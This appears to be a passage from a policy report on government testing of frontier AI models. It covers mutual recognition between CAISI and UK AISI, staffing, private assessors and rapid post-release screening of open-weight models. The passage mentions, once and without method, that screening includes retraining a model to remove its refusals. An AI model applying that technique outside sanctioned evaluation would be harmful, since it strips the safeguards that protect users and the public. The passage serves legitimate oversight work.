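#### Sharing results

CAISI and UK AISI could each evaluate half the models and accept the other's results. They have already worked together on Kimi K3. EU regulation of medical devices provides a legal precedent, because a certificate from one notified body is valid throughout the EU.

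Two governments would need to agree on the tests before they could accept each other's reviews. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the EU's code, the American state laws and CAISI's own arrangements don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. It adds that a single international standard would give industry one target to lobby. A mistake by one office would also affect both countries. The two governments could not share everything, since each has secret information about weapons that it may not want to show even an ally.

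The safest arrangement would be for each country to accept the other's automated tests and do its own classified work on the few models that looked dangerous. That would save less than half the work but avoid most of the duplication. Each government would still decide for itself whether to allow a release.

### Are there too many developers for government to test directly?

The Institute for Security and Technology argues for government testing on the grounds that there are only about five frontier laboratories. It says private assessors make sense when there is too much work for a government to do itself, as with cloud software.

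There are many more developers of open-weight models, and at least 13 released a model with more than 300 billion parameters in the past year. The institute's argument still mostly holds, because forty full reviews a year would need about 30 people, less than a third of UK AISI's technical staff, and screening would reduce that number. The workload depends more on the number of models than on the number of companies, so the argument would fail if the law counted every size, reasoning version and outside modification as a separate model. The institute accepts that the volume could grow as versions multiply, and considers a mix of public and private testing reasonable.

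The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* makes a different case for private verifiers. It argues that nobody yet has tests good enough to call a powerful model safe, and that a licensed industry would attract money and talent to develop them. It says the strongest independent work comes from a few small organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. This is a good argument for research grants but a weak one for relying on private assessors soon, because new firms would mostly compete with CAISI for the same people for the first few years.

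Private assessors would be most useful as extra capacity. CAISI could accredit a few, keep them under contract, and assign them screens or automated tests when several models arrived together. With two outside teams on call, an office with four teams of its own could start testing six models at once. CAISI would pay the assessors, choose which models they tested, and keep the classified work and the final decision. This would avoid most of the conflicts of interest that arise when a developer hires its own examiner. CAISI would have to pay the firms even in quiet months, because no firm will keep six specialists available without payment.

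### When a developer publishes without notice

If Chinese developers submitted nothing, a mandate would get only about ten of the 40 covered models evaluated before release. For the rest, the government's only option would be to test them quickly after release.

Evaluators would watch Hugging Face, ModelScope and developers' own announcements. On the day a covered model appeared, they would download it, record its hash and start loading it onto servers already reserved. Over the next few days they would run the same screen as for submitted models, including retraining the model to remove refusals. If it did unusually well at hacking, they would warn the makers of affected software before finishing the report. The few models that needed a full review would then get one. CAISI took 22 days on GLM-5.2, which suggests a full review could take three to four weeks.

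This would need few extra staff, because the other 30 models would leave the queue for pre-release screening. But the evaluators would have to be on call and willing to drop other work. If three teams had dropped other work in April 2026, when five large models came out within five days, they could have screened all five within 12 days of release, and finished the most capable one sooner by starting with it.

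A warning is useful only if someone can act on it. The June executive order told the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, where companies could choose to work with the government to find and confirm software flaws and distribute fixes. The clearinghouse is an obvious place to send an urgent finding about a new model. No patch exists for a biological risk, so evaluators would have to alert health officials and the companies that make synthetic DNA, which can check suspicious orders more carefully.

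The government could also make it worthwhile for foreign developers to give notice. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies ban frontier models from government devices until the models have had a recognised safety evaluation, and refuse to buy services that rely on unevaluated models for sensitive work. Congress could go further and stop American cloud companies from selling access to a covered model until CAISI had screened it. A developer that submitted its weights early could then have its model on American clouds on launch day, while one that gave no notice would have to wait a week or two. Alibaba and Mistral might well care about that delay. The rule wouldn't affect people who download the model and run it themselves, and it would be fair only if CAISI reliably finished its screens on time.

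Evaluators would also need to learn how people use a model after its release. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that incident-reporting rules assume the developer can see how its model is used, and the developer of an open-weight model usually can't. Cloud companies that host the model and security firms that investigate attacks are more likely to notice misuse, so a reporting duty for open weights should apply to them.
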